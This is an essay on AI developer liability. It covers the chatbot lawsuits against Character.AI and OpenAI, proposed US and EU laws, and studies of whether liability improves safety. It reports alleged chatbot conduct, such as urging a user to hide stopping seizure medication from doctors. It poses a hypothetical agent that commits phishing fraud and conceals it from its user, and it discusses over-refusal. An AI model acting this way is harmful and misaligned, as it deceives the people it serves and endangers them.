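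Compulsory incident reporting, which Schwarcz and Wolff favour and Australia plans to introduce, doesn't require anyone to sue first. It would help victims who don't know that a model harmed them, and other developers could learn from the reports. But a developer can report only the incidents it has noticed, and if plaintiffs can use the reports, it has another reason not to look for incidents too carefully. Keeping the reports out of court would reduce that problem but deprive victims of evidence.

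Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes to liability would be enough, because evidence that a developer caused harm will cost it money as long as it has to compensate victims. He finds this especially worrying for AI because developers have most of the expertise and information needed to understand new dangers, such as models that evade human control. Some of those dangers could also bankrupt a developer, and extra damages do little to deter a company that would already lose everything. He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate, with independent experts empowered to check their work.

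If the law required the chatbot company to do its study, the company could no longer save money by skipping it, but it could still design the study to find as little as possible. Wagner (2004) warned that regulation, too, can discourage honest investigation if companies that assess their own harms face stricter rules as a result. She added that when the stakes are high, companies also spend money discrediting other people's research.

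## What developers can be sued for today

How much a developer fears lawsuits depends on which losses courts will make it pay for, and that fear can lead it either to prevent harm or to avoid learning about it. Many of the examples so far assumed strict liability, but in December 2026 American developers faced a weaker standard, a duty of reasonable care, which covers some kinds of harm much better than others. They also faced a growing number of lawsuits that no jury appears to have decided.

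### Losses that negligence leaves out

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, and it helps people much less when they have only lost money or suffered distress.

Suppose an AI agent takes a card-payment network offline for a day without damaging any equipment, and 100,000 cafés lose $3,000 each in sales. The harm is $300 million, but the cafés probably can't recover any of it from the developer in a negligence suit. Courts restrict such claims because one mistake can cost many people money, and judges see no obvious point at which to cut off liability. For agents that mostly handle money and data, damages could therefore stay low however much harm the agents do, contrary to Weil's claim that liability scales with harm.

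Ramakrishnan wants courts to make an exception when a model causes financial or emotional injury by acting much like a person committing a serious wrong, such as fraud. If an agent stole someone's savings, that person could then sue the agent's developer for negligence. The cafés would probably still lose if an ordinary mistake caused the outage.

Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases often claim products liability too. Developers answer that a chatbot isn't a product, and courts haven't settled the question. The answer may matter less than it seems, because strict products liability works best against manufacturing defects, like a flaw in one soda bottle. Every copy of a model is the same, so most plaintiffs will have to challenge its design or its warnings. In 1998 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law judges often follow, recommended judging a design by weighing its risks against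 its usefulness. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that this is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Treating a model as a product would still help some victims, because products liability lets a jury infer a defect from certain malfunctions and can also make companies that supplied a product's parts liable.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on this question came in a case against Character.AI, a startup whose users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had felt he was in love with one of its chatbots, killed himself. She alleged that the company neither alerted her nor offered him help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026). Her claims included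 product liability, negligence, wrongful death and unfair trade practices, as listed in *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. She also sued the company's founders and Google, where the founders had worked before and after their time at Character.AI.

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case. In a filing quoted by George Mason University (2026), it compared the suit to failed ones over music, films and video games, and argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. It also said that products liability doesn't cover a service or intangible ideas, and that Garcia had not identified any legal duty the company owed.

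In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She ruled before either side had presented its evidence, and other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's decision.

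No higher court reviewed the ruling, because the two sides settled in January 2026. The defendants also settled four other families' cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported, but the terms were not available. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). When a settlement is confidential, the defendant learns what such a death costs but other developers have to guess, so they have less reason to change their plans than they would after a public verdict.

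Kentucky sued Character.AI over advice to users to starve or harm themselves, and Pennsylvania alleges that the company's software poses as a doctor. The week after Kentucky sued, in October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of its technology, though *KI-Entwickler Character.AI meldet Insolvenz an* (cash.ch) reports that the licence isn't exclusive and others could still bid.

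We can't tell how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy, since the company also had copyright disputes and had lost its chief executive to Disney. But the case illustrates the judgment-proof problem, because bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits against a company, and people with new claims may recover little. The families who settled were better placed because they had also sued Google.

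### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, and many other lawsuits followed. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it has said that Adam's misuse and unauthorized use of ChatGPT caused or contributed to any harm.

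At the end of January 2026, a California judge grouped the suits so that one court could manage the evidence and decide the legal questions they share. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while the National Law Review counted 12. The cases came from courts in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. In August, a year after the Raines sued, the court was choosing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, the model most of these suits are about, from ChatGPT.

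In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, alleged in a wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4o had drawn up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medicine and had urged her not to tell her doctors. She died two days after her last dose. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the family relies on OpenAI's published rules for its models, which firmly prohibit reproducing copyrighted text but give less weight to the guidance on regulated medical advice. The family argues that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard Wan needed.

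This is a clever way to prove carelessness, because the jury wouldn't have to design a precaution. It also raises Ramakrishnan's worry about models that refuse too much. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, and a ban on all guidance about prescriptions would deny many of them harmless answers. The company could also make itself look better in a future case by publishing vaguer rules. OpenAI hasn't yet answered the family's claims in court.

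#### Victims who never used the chatbot

Outsiders, whom Weil most wants liability to protect, are also suing. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had worsened his mental illness. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause one of the resulting suits while the state cases went ahead. The ruling was procedural, so we can infer little from it about whether OpenAI will have to pay.

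Survivors of the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and victims' relatives have brought a harder case, alleging that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the accused gunman. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It later added that a chatbot isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

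If the court finds no duty, it won't matter how careful OpenAI was, and the families will lose before they reach a jury. Other courts might reason the same way when someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers. If the court finds a duty, developers will have to consider how closely to watch private conversations and when to call the police.

One case suggests that courts can act quickly to protect an outsider before she is hurt, if she knows what to ask for. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Her lawyer said that within a business day, a San Francisco judge ordered the man's account to stay blocked. OpenAI also had to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day before she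 sued, as soon as it learned of the situation, but her lawyer accused it of refusing to do so for months.

#### States, and what juries may award

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's courts. They allege that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Texas, for example, relies on its law against deceptive trade practices (The Post Newspaper, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). Under such laws, a state can generally win penalties for misleading the public without proving that a chatbot caused any particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case.

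Lawsuits against social media companies are the nearest guide to what these suits could cost. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their platforms had addicted her. In August Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state and territory, and to change Instagram and Facebook. *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports both figures. The states' settlements are worth up to 3,000 times the award, which suggests AI developers may have more to fear from state officials than from individual victims. But thousands of other people are suing the social media companies, so the private total could still become large.

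### What the companies have changed

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. In November 2025, while Garcia's suit was pending, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which critics considered too eager to please. No jury had made either company pay damages by then, so the timing fits Weil's view that the expectation of damages can be enough to make a company act more safely.

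The companies also faced bad publicity, worried parents and politicians. The Los Angeles Times reports that the high-profile lawsuits led California lawmakers to pass new chatbot safety bills. A lawsuit can therefore make a product safer by prompting legislation, even if the damages alone would not have.

These changes are weak evidence about how well liability would prevent catastrophes. A company that receives several similar complaints can see a pattern, and parental controls are a fairly cheap response. But a catastrophe might happen without any smaller cases before it.

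The sums are also small for OpenAI. If each of the 13 grouped cases cost it $6 million, as in the social media verdict, it would owe $78 million, less than a hundredth of 1% of its $852 billion valuation. We can learn from these cases how a rich company responds to repeated, publicised injuries that it can afford to pay for, but almost nothing about how it would respond to a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin.

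### When nobody told the agent to break the law

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 would address a different gap. Weil, who helped design it, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to steal people's identities with phishing emails, which trick them into revealing passwords or personal details. It hides what it is doing, so even a careful user wouldn't notice.

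The user isn't liable in this example because he neither intended the theft nor was careless. Weil expects a negligence suit against the developer to fail too if the victims can't name a precaution the developer should have taken.

Under SB 358, plaintiffs would instead need to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay, however careful it had been. Because fraud depends on what the wrongdoer knew and intended, the bill would require courts to presume that the agent had whatever state of mind they would infer from a human who behaved the same way, though the developer could try to rebut this. The bill had not become law when Weil described it in June 2025.

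This narrow form of strict liability avoids some of the objections to broader ones. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer of the programming tutor would owe nothing if a student chose to steal, because the student intended the theft. For the same reason, the bill wouldn't help victims whose attacker used a model to harm them intentionally and has no money to pay damages. The bill could also lead developers to warn every customer that an agent might break the law, and then argue that the customer should have foreseen it.

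#### Letting a jury infer carelessness

Ramakrishnan would help the same victims by extending the malfunction doctrine to negligence law. In products liability cases, this doctrine allows a jury to infer a defect from the way the product failed. In negligence cases, it would apply when a model's behavior closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety people are entitled to expect. The plaintiff could then take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

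Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave Axios an example of such an inference: if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may not need to examine the software to find fault. An AI agent that steals is a similar case, because an agent that works properly doesn't steal.

The developer could still win if it persuaded the jury that it had tested the agent thoroughly and that nobody could have predicted the theft. Under SB 358, it would be liable even then. The bill therefore gives a developer more reason to hold back an agent whose behavior nobody can predict, while the malfunction doctrine mostly gives it a reason to collect evidence that it was careful. Judges could adopt the doctrine without waiting for a legislature, which is an advantage because legislatures rarely make it easier to sue.

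### Bills to make AI a product

The AI LEAD Act would settle by statute whether AI systems are products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers in federal court over careless design, missing warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Its definition of harm includes financial loss and emotional distress, which negligence law often leaves out. States could still pass stronger laws. After the Hugging Face attack, Axios described a law about intimate images as the main AI-specific law Congress had enacted, so the bill had evidently not passed by then. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

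The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a similar bill for state legislatures, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It has no legal force unless a state adopts it. The bill would classify frontier models as products even when customers use them as an online service, and it would bar developers from arguing in their defense that the model acted on its own.

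The model bill keeps the existing tests for a defective product but directs courts to consider whether a person could have understood the AI model's operations and stopped them in time, whether the developer protected the model from theft and misuse, and whether independent people had tested it under realistic conditions. Following government rules or industry practice would not be enough by itself to avoid liability.

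Everyone who helped cause the harm, including companies that adapted or deployed the model, could each owe the victim the full amount, and they would then divide it among themselves. An outside company that greatly changed the model in an unforeseeable way could take the developer's place as manufacturer. The developer would have to prove that this had happened, and ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't count.

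Developers would also have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years, and a court could assume that any records they couldn't produce were unfavourable. This is a sensible partial answer to deliberate ignorance, because skipping tests or destroying the results would no longer reliably help a developer in court. But victims would still have to link their injury to the model first. Proving that link was the main difficulty in the earlier chatbot example, so the company might still prefer not to do the study.

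### Strict liability above a threshold

The Future of Life Institute's other model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), covers only disasters. It would make a frontier developer strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, or destroyed $1 billion of property, whether in one event or over 12 months. The bill would cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it would exempt businesses that merely used them. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving modified copies.

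The threshold exempts most useful applications from strict liability, but it also creates a sharp jump in what developers owe. A careful developer would owe nothing for an accident that destroyed $990 million of property, but the full $1.01 billion if the accident destroyed that much. Under the 12-month rule, courts might also have to decide whether suicides linked to a chatbot add up to a catastrophe, since a very widely used chatbot might contribute to 100 separate deaths in a year.

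The bill would probably work best for harms of a few billion dollars, which the largest developers can pay for. It would do less to prevent a $200 billion disaster, because a developer with $5 billion in assets would still choose the basic safety regime. Its key provisions don't include compulsory insurance or punitive damages for near misses.

### Dean Ball's objections

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks Americans have tried something like this before and should be wary of repeating it. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* describes how mid-20th-century judges and scholars, including Justice Traynor, made manufacturers liable for injuries that contracts had previously left to the buyer. They expected companies to compete on safety and insurers to spread the costs. Ball says that instead a few lucky plaintiffs and their lawyers grew rich, while many useful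 things became expensive or disappeared. Vaccine makers left the market, medical malpractice premiums rose 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, and public pools removed their diving boards.

Ball also distrusts juries on difficult questions of causation. A San Francisco jury awarded $289 million, later reduced to $21 million, to a groundskeeper who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer, although the Environmental Protection Agency considered this unlikely. Similar claims have cost the manufacturer and its parent company more than $10 billion. Ball also cites the World Health Organization in the company's favor, but its cancer research agency had classified the chemical as probably carcinogenic in 2015, so the jury had more evidence than he suggests. The chatbot cases raise the same difficulty, because a jury will have to decide whether a conversation caused a suicide.

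Ball's history gives good reason to worry that liability can push good products off the market along with dangerous ones. It is a weaker argument against the suits now in court, because most of the changes he describes made liability stricter, and he suggests negligence might be the better standard for AI. He also accepts that ordinary users shouldn't bear every risk of a technology they can't inspect.

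In Part II, Ball suggests relying more on contracts. AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate who pays if something goes wrong, with more generous terms for a florist than for a hospital. Taking part would shield developers from tort claims. This could work well for business customers, but the owner of a computer wrecked by a worm has no contract with the developer, and neither negotiating party has much reason to protect outsiders. Ball would let contracts provide for outsiders and let lawmakers set minimum terms, so outsiders would depend mainly on those minimums for protection. He doesn't expect contracts to handle catastrophes. He doubts that liability alone does either, because he thinks managers tend to ignore such extreme losses.

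### Waivers, shields and federal pre-emption

Software companies usually require customers to accept terms that disclaim the company's liability, and Ball credits these terms with much of software's freedom from lawsuits. Courts stopped enforcing similar disclaimers for physical products in the 1960s. The terms can't bind someone who never agreed to them, so they protect a developer much better against claims from its users than against claims from outsiders.

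Contracts can also make a business customer repay the developer for any damages. Suppose such a clause moves $3 million of expected liability from a developer to a hospital. If the hospital understands the risk, it will pay about $3 million less for the model, so the developer will still bear the cost. If the hospital estimates the risk at only $500,000, the developer keeps the other $2.5 million and loses most of its reason to make the model safer. Both of the Future of Life Institute's model bills would void these clauses and stop developers from relying on waivers.

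Some legislators want to protect developers instead. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would shield a developer from certain lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use its AI in their work, if the developer publishes information about how the model works and where it fails. The professional would remain responsible for checking the advice. That makes sense for errors an expert can spot, but an expert may be unable to notice a subtle flaw in a diagnosis. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it.

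Federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state law, could affect far more cases, because tort law belongs mainly to the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to propose a federal law that would override them. An executive order can't abolish state tort law by itself, and the effect of a statute would depend on its wording. If Congress blocked only state laws written specifically for AI, SB 358 and the model bills would have no effect, but families could still sue for negligence. If it blocked all state claims over AI without creating a federal one, most victims would be unable to sue.

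Frazier complains about a patchwork of state laws. Weil replies that strict liability gives companies no rules to follow, so a developer has the same reason to be safe in every state. He is right about precautions, but states would still differ on which injuries count and how much to award, and insurers would have to price those differences. Weil is open to federal liability rules, which Congress could combine with insurance and testing requirements, but he objects to removing the states' rules without replacing them.

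### Europe's new rules

The European Union has gone further than the United States in treating AI as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI systems, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, and the maker can't use a contract to exclude its liability. To decide whether a system is defective, courts consider several factors, including how it may change by learning after its release.

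The directive also addresses several problems of proof that American plaintiffs face. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has presented a plausible claim, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use, much as Ramakrishnan proposes. If a system is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court may presume a defect or a causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

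Its coverage has large gaps, however. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that they don't use for work. If a worm destroyed someone's home computer, that person could sue under the directive, but the cafés that lost a day's sales could not, and neither could a company like Hugging Face. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. This exception is serious for AI, because the behaviour that worries researchers most may be behaviour that nobody yet knows how to detect.

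A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of the remaining claims. It covered cases in which victims have to prove fault under national law, including claims by companies. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's new liability rules for software still cover defective AI products, although Ball took the withdrawal to mean that they would leave out AI. Businesses and people with purely financial losses still depend on the separate laws of 27 countries.

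## Whether liability has made other industries safer

Lawsuits over AI are too recent to show whether the threat of paying damages makes AI safer. Employers, drivers, doctors and manufacturers have faced that threat for much longer, and economists have tried to measure how these groups responded.

Accidents themselves lead to lawsuits, so comparing states with many lawsuits to states with few would be misleading. The better studies look for a change in the law that affected some people but not others. For example, if road deaths rose by 10% in states that restricted lawsuits and by 4% elsewhere, the restrictions may have caused the six-point difference. That estimate would be wrong if something else that affects road deaths changed in those states at about the same time.

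### Workplaces

An American employee who is hurt at work generally can't sue the employer. Instead, the employer's workers' compensation insurance pays set benefits, whether or not anyone was careless. For employers above a certain size, the premium also rises with their own past claims, which insurers call experience rating. This is the closest existing example of a charge that grows with the harm a company does, as Weil expects AI liability to.

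Viscusi and Moore (1989) used a 1982 household survey and new federal data on deaths at work to see how fatality rates varied with workers' compensation benefits. Generous benefits raise premiums, which gives employers more reason to prevent injuries, but they might also make workers less careful. The effect on employers was larger. The estimates imply that the fatality rate would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation. However, places with generous benefits may have had safer workplaces for other reasons, and data from about one year can't rule that out. The 20% figure also extrapolates from differences in benefits to having no benefits.

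Later studies tested experience rating more directly. California's rating bureau, WCIRB (2023), compared employers that had just qualified for it with unrated employers of similar size and industry. Three years after the first rating, claim frequency had fallen 17% more at the newly rated firms. Neuhauser (2012) estimated that extending experience rating to more small employers would reduce their injuries and costs by 8% to 16%.

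These figures come from claims, which an employer can reduce by preventing injuries or by discouraging workers from reporting them. Neuhauser argued that his result was a real improvement in safety. Evidence from British Columbia, which introduced a modest form of experience rating in 1986, is less reassuring. In *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs*, Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason (2006) found fewer claims for short-term disability and for medical care alone, but no change in the cost of most types of claim. The drop in claims may not mean that workplaces became safer, because minor injuries, though probably the easiest to prevent, are also the easiest to leave unreported.

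Ontario considerably strengthened experience rating in its workers' compensation system in 2004. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) followed 21,558 firms there and found that many kinds of claim fell, including claims for permanent impairment. But claims had already been falling, and the change applied to every firm, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The researchers thought the uneven pattern suggested that firms may have been managing claims and costs. Reviews of this research disagree. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* found no clear evidence that economic incentives reduce injuries, but two earlier reviews, which included some studies it had missed, found that they do.

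An AI developer would face the same temptation to hide incidents if its premium depended on the ones it reported. Workplace deaths are much harder to hide, which is a good reason to take Viscusi and Moore's older study seriously despite its simpler design.

Neuhauser also found that insurers are unlikely to adjust small employers' premiums for their safety records unless the law requires it. After one $10,000 claim, an experience-rated employer paid about 15.6% more than the standard premium, while an unrated one paid about 0.5% more. On a $20,000 premium, over the three years that a claim counts, the rated employer would pay about $9,400 extra, nearly the full amount of the claim, and the unrated one about $300. This supports Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about whether AI insurers would voluntarily reward safer developers. A law that requires developers to buy insurance may also have to require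 that premiums depend on their safety records.

### Roads

Sixteen American states had adopted no-fault car insurance by 1975. Under this system, injured drivers claim from their own insurers and can sue the other driver only if the injury passes a severity threshold. Careless drivers are therefore less likely to be sued.

Most states that adopted no-fault laws made insurance compulsory at the same time, so it was hard to tell which change had affected road deaths. Cohen and Dehejia separated the two effects in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2003) by comparing no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but still allowed ordinary lawsuits. Using data from 1970 to 1998, they estimated that no-fault laws raised deaths by about 6%, which would be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationwide. Deaths also rose more where the threshold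 for suing was higher, as we'd expect if the loss of liability caused the increase.

When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the four-year window around each change in the law, the estimate shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute the loss of significance to the smaller sample, but the smaller estimate could also mean that part of the 6% came from slower changes unrelated to liability. Some earlier studies had found that no-fault laws increased deaths, while others found that they reduced deaths or made no difference. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, nearly a dozen attempts to answer the question have produced mixed evidence.

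Cohen and Dehejia also found evidence that insurance itself can increase road deaths. Compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%, and each point seems to have raised road deaths by about 2%. Newly insured drivers had less to lose from an accident and apparently drove less carefully. The laws had no clear effect on total deaths, perhaps because drivers who stayed uninsured took more care to avoid attention. *On the Road Again*, a later study of US states from 1982 to 2006, found more road deaths where the law required drivers to carry more insurance.

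These results are a reason for caution about Weil's plan to require developers to carry insurance. But drivers already have a reason to be careful, because they can die in their own accidents. An AI company's engineers are in no physical danger from a worm that wrecks strangers' computers, so the threat of paying damages could matter more to developers than it does to drivers.

### Medicine

Doctors who fear lawsuits may take more care, or they may practice defensive medicine, ordering tests and operations that don't help the patient. Defensive medicine is hard to study because there are few places where some patients can sue and similar patients can't, as NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) points out.

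Active-duty service members can't sue over negligent care at American military hospitals, but their families can, and so can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. When a base hospital closes, service members who move to civilian hospitals gain the right to sue, and the change is unrelated to their health. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used these closures to estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduces spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that doctors respond to liability, but mostly by taking extra precautions that don't help patients.

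That conclusion may be too harsh on liability. Doctors at a military hospital treat service members, who can't sue, alongside relatives, who can. If the hospital adopts safer procedures because the relatives can sue, service members benefit too, and comparing the two groups won't reveal that benefit.

In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) studied five states that had capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering: Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas. They compared complications that good hospital care can usually prevent, before and after the caps, with the same complications in other states. Preventable harm rose after the caps. The finding covers only certain non-fatal events and depends on only five states, any of which could have changed in other ways. But it doesn't necessarily conflict with the military study. Caps reduce the damages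 that nearly all of a hospital's patients could win, so the hospital may cut back on safety for everyone, whereas a doctor may not treat one patient much differently from the next.

In childbirth, the effect of liability has depended on the details of the rule. Under the traditional "deep pockets" rule, a patient could collect the full damages from any one responsible party, so a careless doctor might leave the hospital to pay. Some states changed the rule so that each defendant paid closer to its own share. Using American birth records from 1989 to 2001, Currie and MacLeod found that this reform reduced both caesarean sections and complications (*First Do No Harm?*, 2008). Caps on damages increased both, though Healthcare Economist's *Tort Reform and Birth Outcomes* (2008) notes that the rise in complications appeared only in some versions of the analysis. The effects were smaller for high-risk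 births, where doctors have less choice about what to do.

Both results fit the theory, because doctors took more care when their own conduct had more effect on what they paid. They also suggest a drawback of the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, under which any company that helped cause an injury could owe the victim the full amount. This protects victims when one of the companies is bankrupt, but it may weaken a company's incentive to be careful if it expects a richer one to pay.

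Other studies found a smaller effect or none. Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, found no link between bad birth outcomes and either malpractice premiums or limits on lawsuits, and suspected that obstetricians were already taking too many precautions. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, which used hospital records from 1979 to 2005, concluded that liability plays "at most a modest role". One likely reason is that premiums depend largely on a doctor's specialty and location, so a surgeon may save little by being careful.

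A model that refuses a harmless question, as Ramakrishnan fears, is the AI equivalent of an unnecessary medical test. The military study is fairly good evidence that professionals do respond to lawsuits by being overly cautious. But somebody else usually pays for a needless scan, whereas a developer whose model refuses too often may lose customers, which should restrain it somewhat.

### New products

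Liability can also affect which products companies develop. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers and found that, at the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, apparently because companies tried to design safer products. At very high liability costs, it lowered research spending. The study compared companies in one period, so the link may instead have arisen because firms that did more research made newer products that were expensive to insure.

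Liability can do damage when it falls on a supplier, as it did with medical implants. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material in them. In a January 1993 letter, reprinted in an appendix to Galasso and Luo's *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, DuPont told its customers that doing business with implant makers had become unpredictably and excessively expensive. DuPont and other large suppliers withdrew from the implant market.

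Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier earns $10,000 a year selling plastic to an implant maker and faces a 1% chance each year of a lawsuit that would cost $8 million to defend, even if it won. The expected legal cost is $80,000 a year, so the supplier stops selling, however many lives the implants save. Galasso and Luo (2022) compared patents on implants with patents on other medical technology and found a large fall in new implant inventions. DuPont's own polymer patenting did not fall. This evidence is limited because patents measure inventions rather than the treatments patients receive, and because the fall followed from one unusual set of lawsuits.

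In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act to protect suppliers of implant materials and parts. According to a draft of the president's signing statement, the Domestic Policy Council's *Statement of the President* (1998), courts had never found these suppliers liable, but the suppliers feared the cost of defending themselves.

An AI developer that sells a model cheaply to a hospital software firm could be in DuPont's position. If the software injures patients and the firm goes bankrupt, the patients' lawyers will look for a richer defendant. The developer might respond by refusing to sell to medical customers. But the case for liability is stronger for a frontier developer than for a plastics supplier, because the developer's training decisions often determine how the final product behaves.

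Lawsuits against manufacturers themselves seem to do less lasting harm. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. During large lawsuits, which lasted seven years on average, a company became about 40% less likely to apply to launch a new product of the kind in dispute. The drop was about half as large for competitors selling the same kind of device. Applications for other kinds of device didn't fall, patenting continued, and launches recovered from about the second year after the lawsuits ended.

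One reason for the delay is that a company's lawyers may advise it not to redesign a product during a lawsuit, because the plaintiffs could use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. AI developers have behaved differently so far. OpenAI, for example, changed ChatGPT while the lawsuits over it were pending. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change it cheaply, and may lose more by leaving it alone than by changing it.

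The devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits had fewer reports of death and injury than earlier ones, and a smaller share of those reports were serious. The companies also gave safety more attention in their patents. But Galasso and Luo didn't know how many patients had used each device, so some of the drop in reports may be because fewer people used the newer ones.

Unpublished reports of device problems made it possible to test whether lawsuits caused the drop in launches. From 1999 to 2019, the Food and Drug Administration let makers of some devices file summaries of malfunctions and injuries that it never published, and it collected 5.8 million of them. Lawsuits were more likely when there were more public reports, but not when there were more unpublished ones. Launches fell where greater publicity had made lawsuits more likely, which supports the idea that the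 lawsuits caused the drop.

The hidden reports also suggest that AI developers are right to expect more lawsuits if their compulsory incident reports become public.

### Where customers and regulators already demand safety

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell doubt that liability adds much safety for many common products, because customers already avoid products with a bad safety record and regulators already require many precautions. They also argue that the legal costs are high, and estimate that getting a dollar to a victim takes about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses.

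John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, two tort scholars, replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They think Polinsky and Shavell dismiss the safety benefits on little evidence. They also object to judging the law only by accidents prevented and dollars spent, because the law also gives an injured person a way to hold the responsible company to account.

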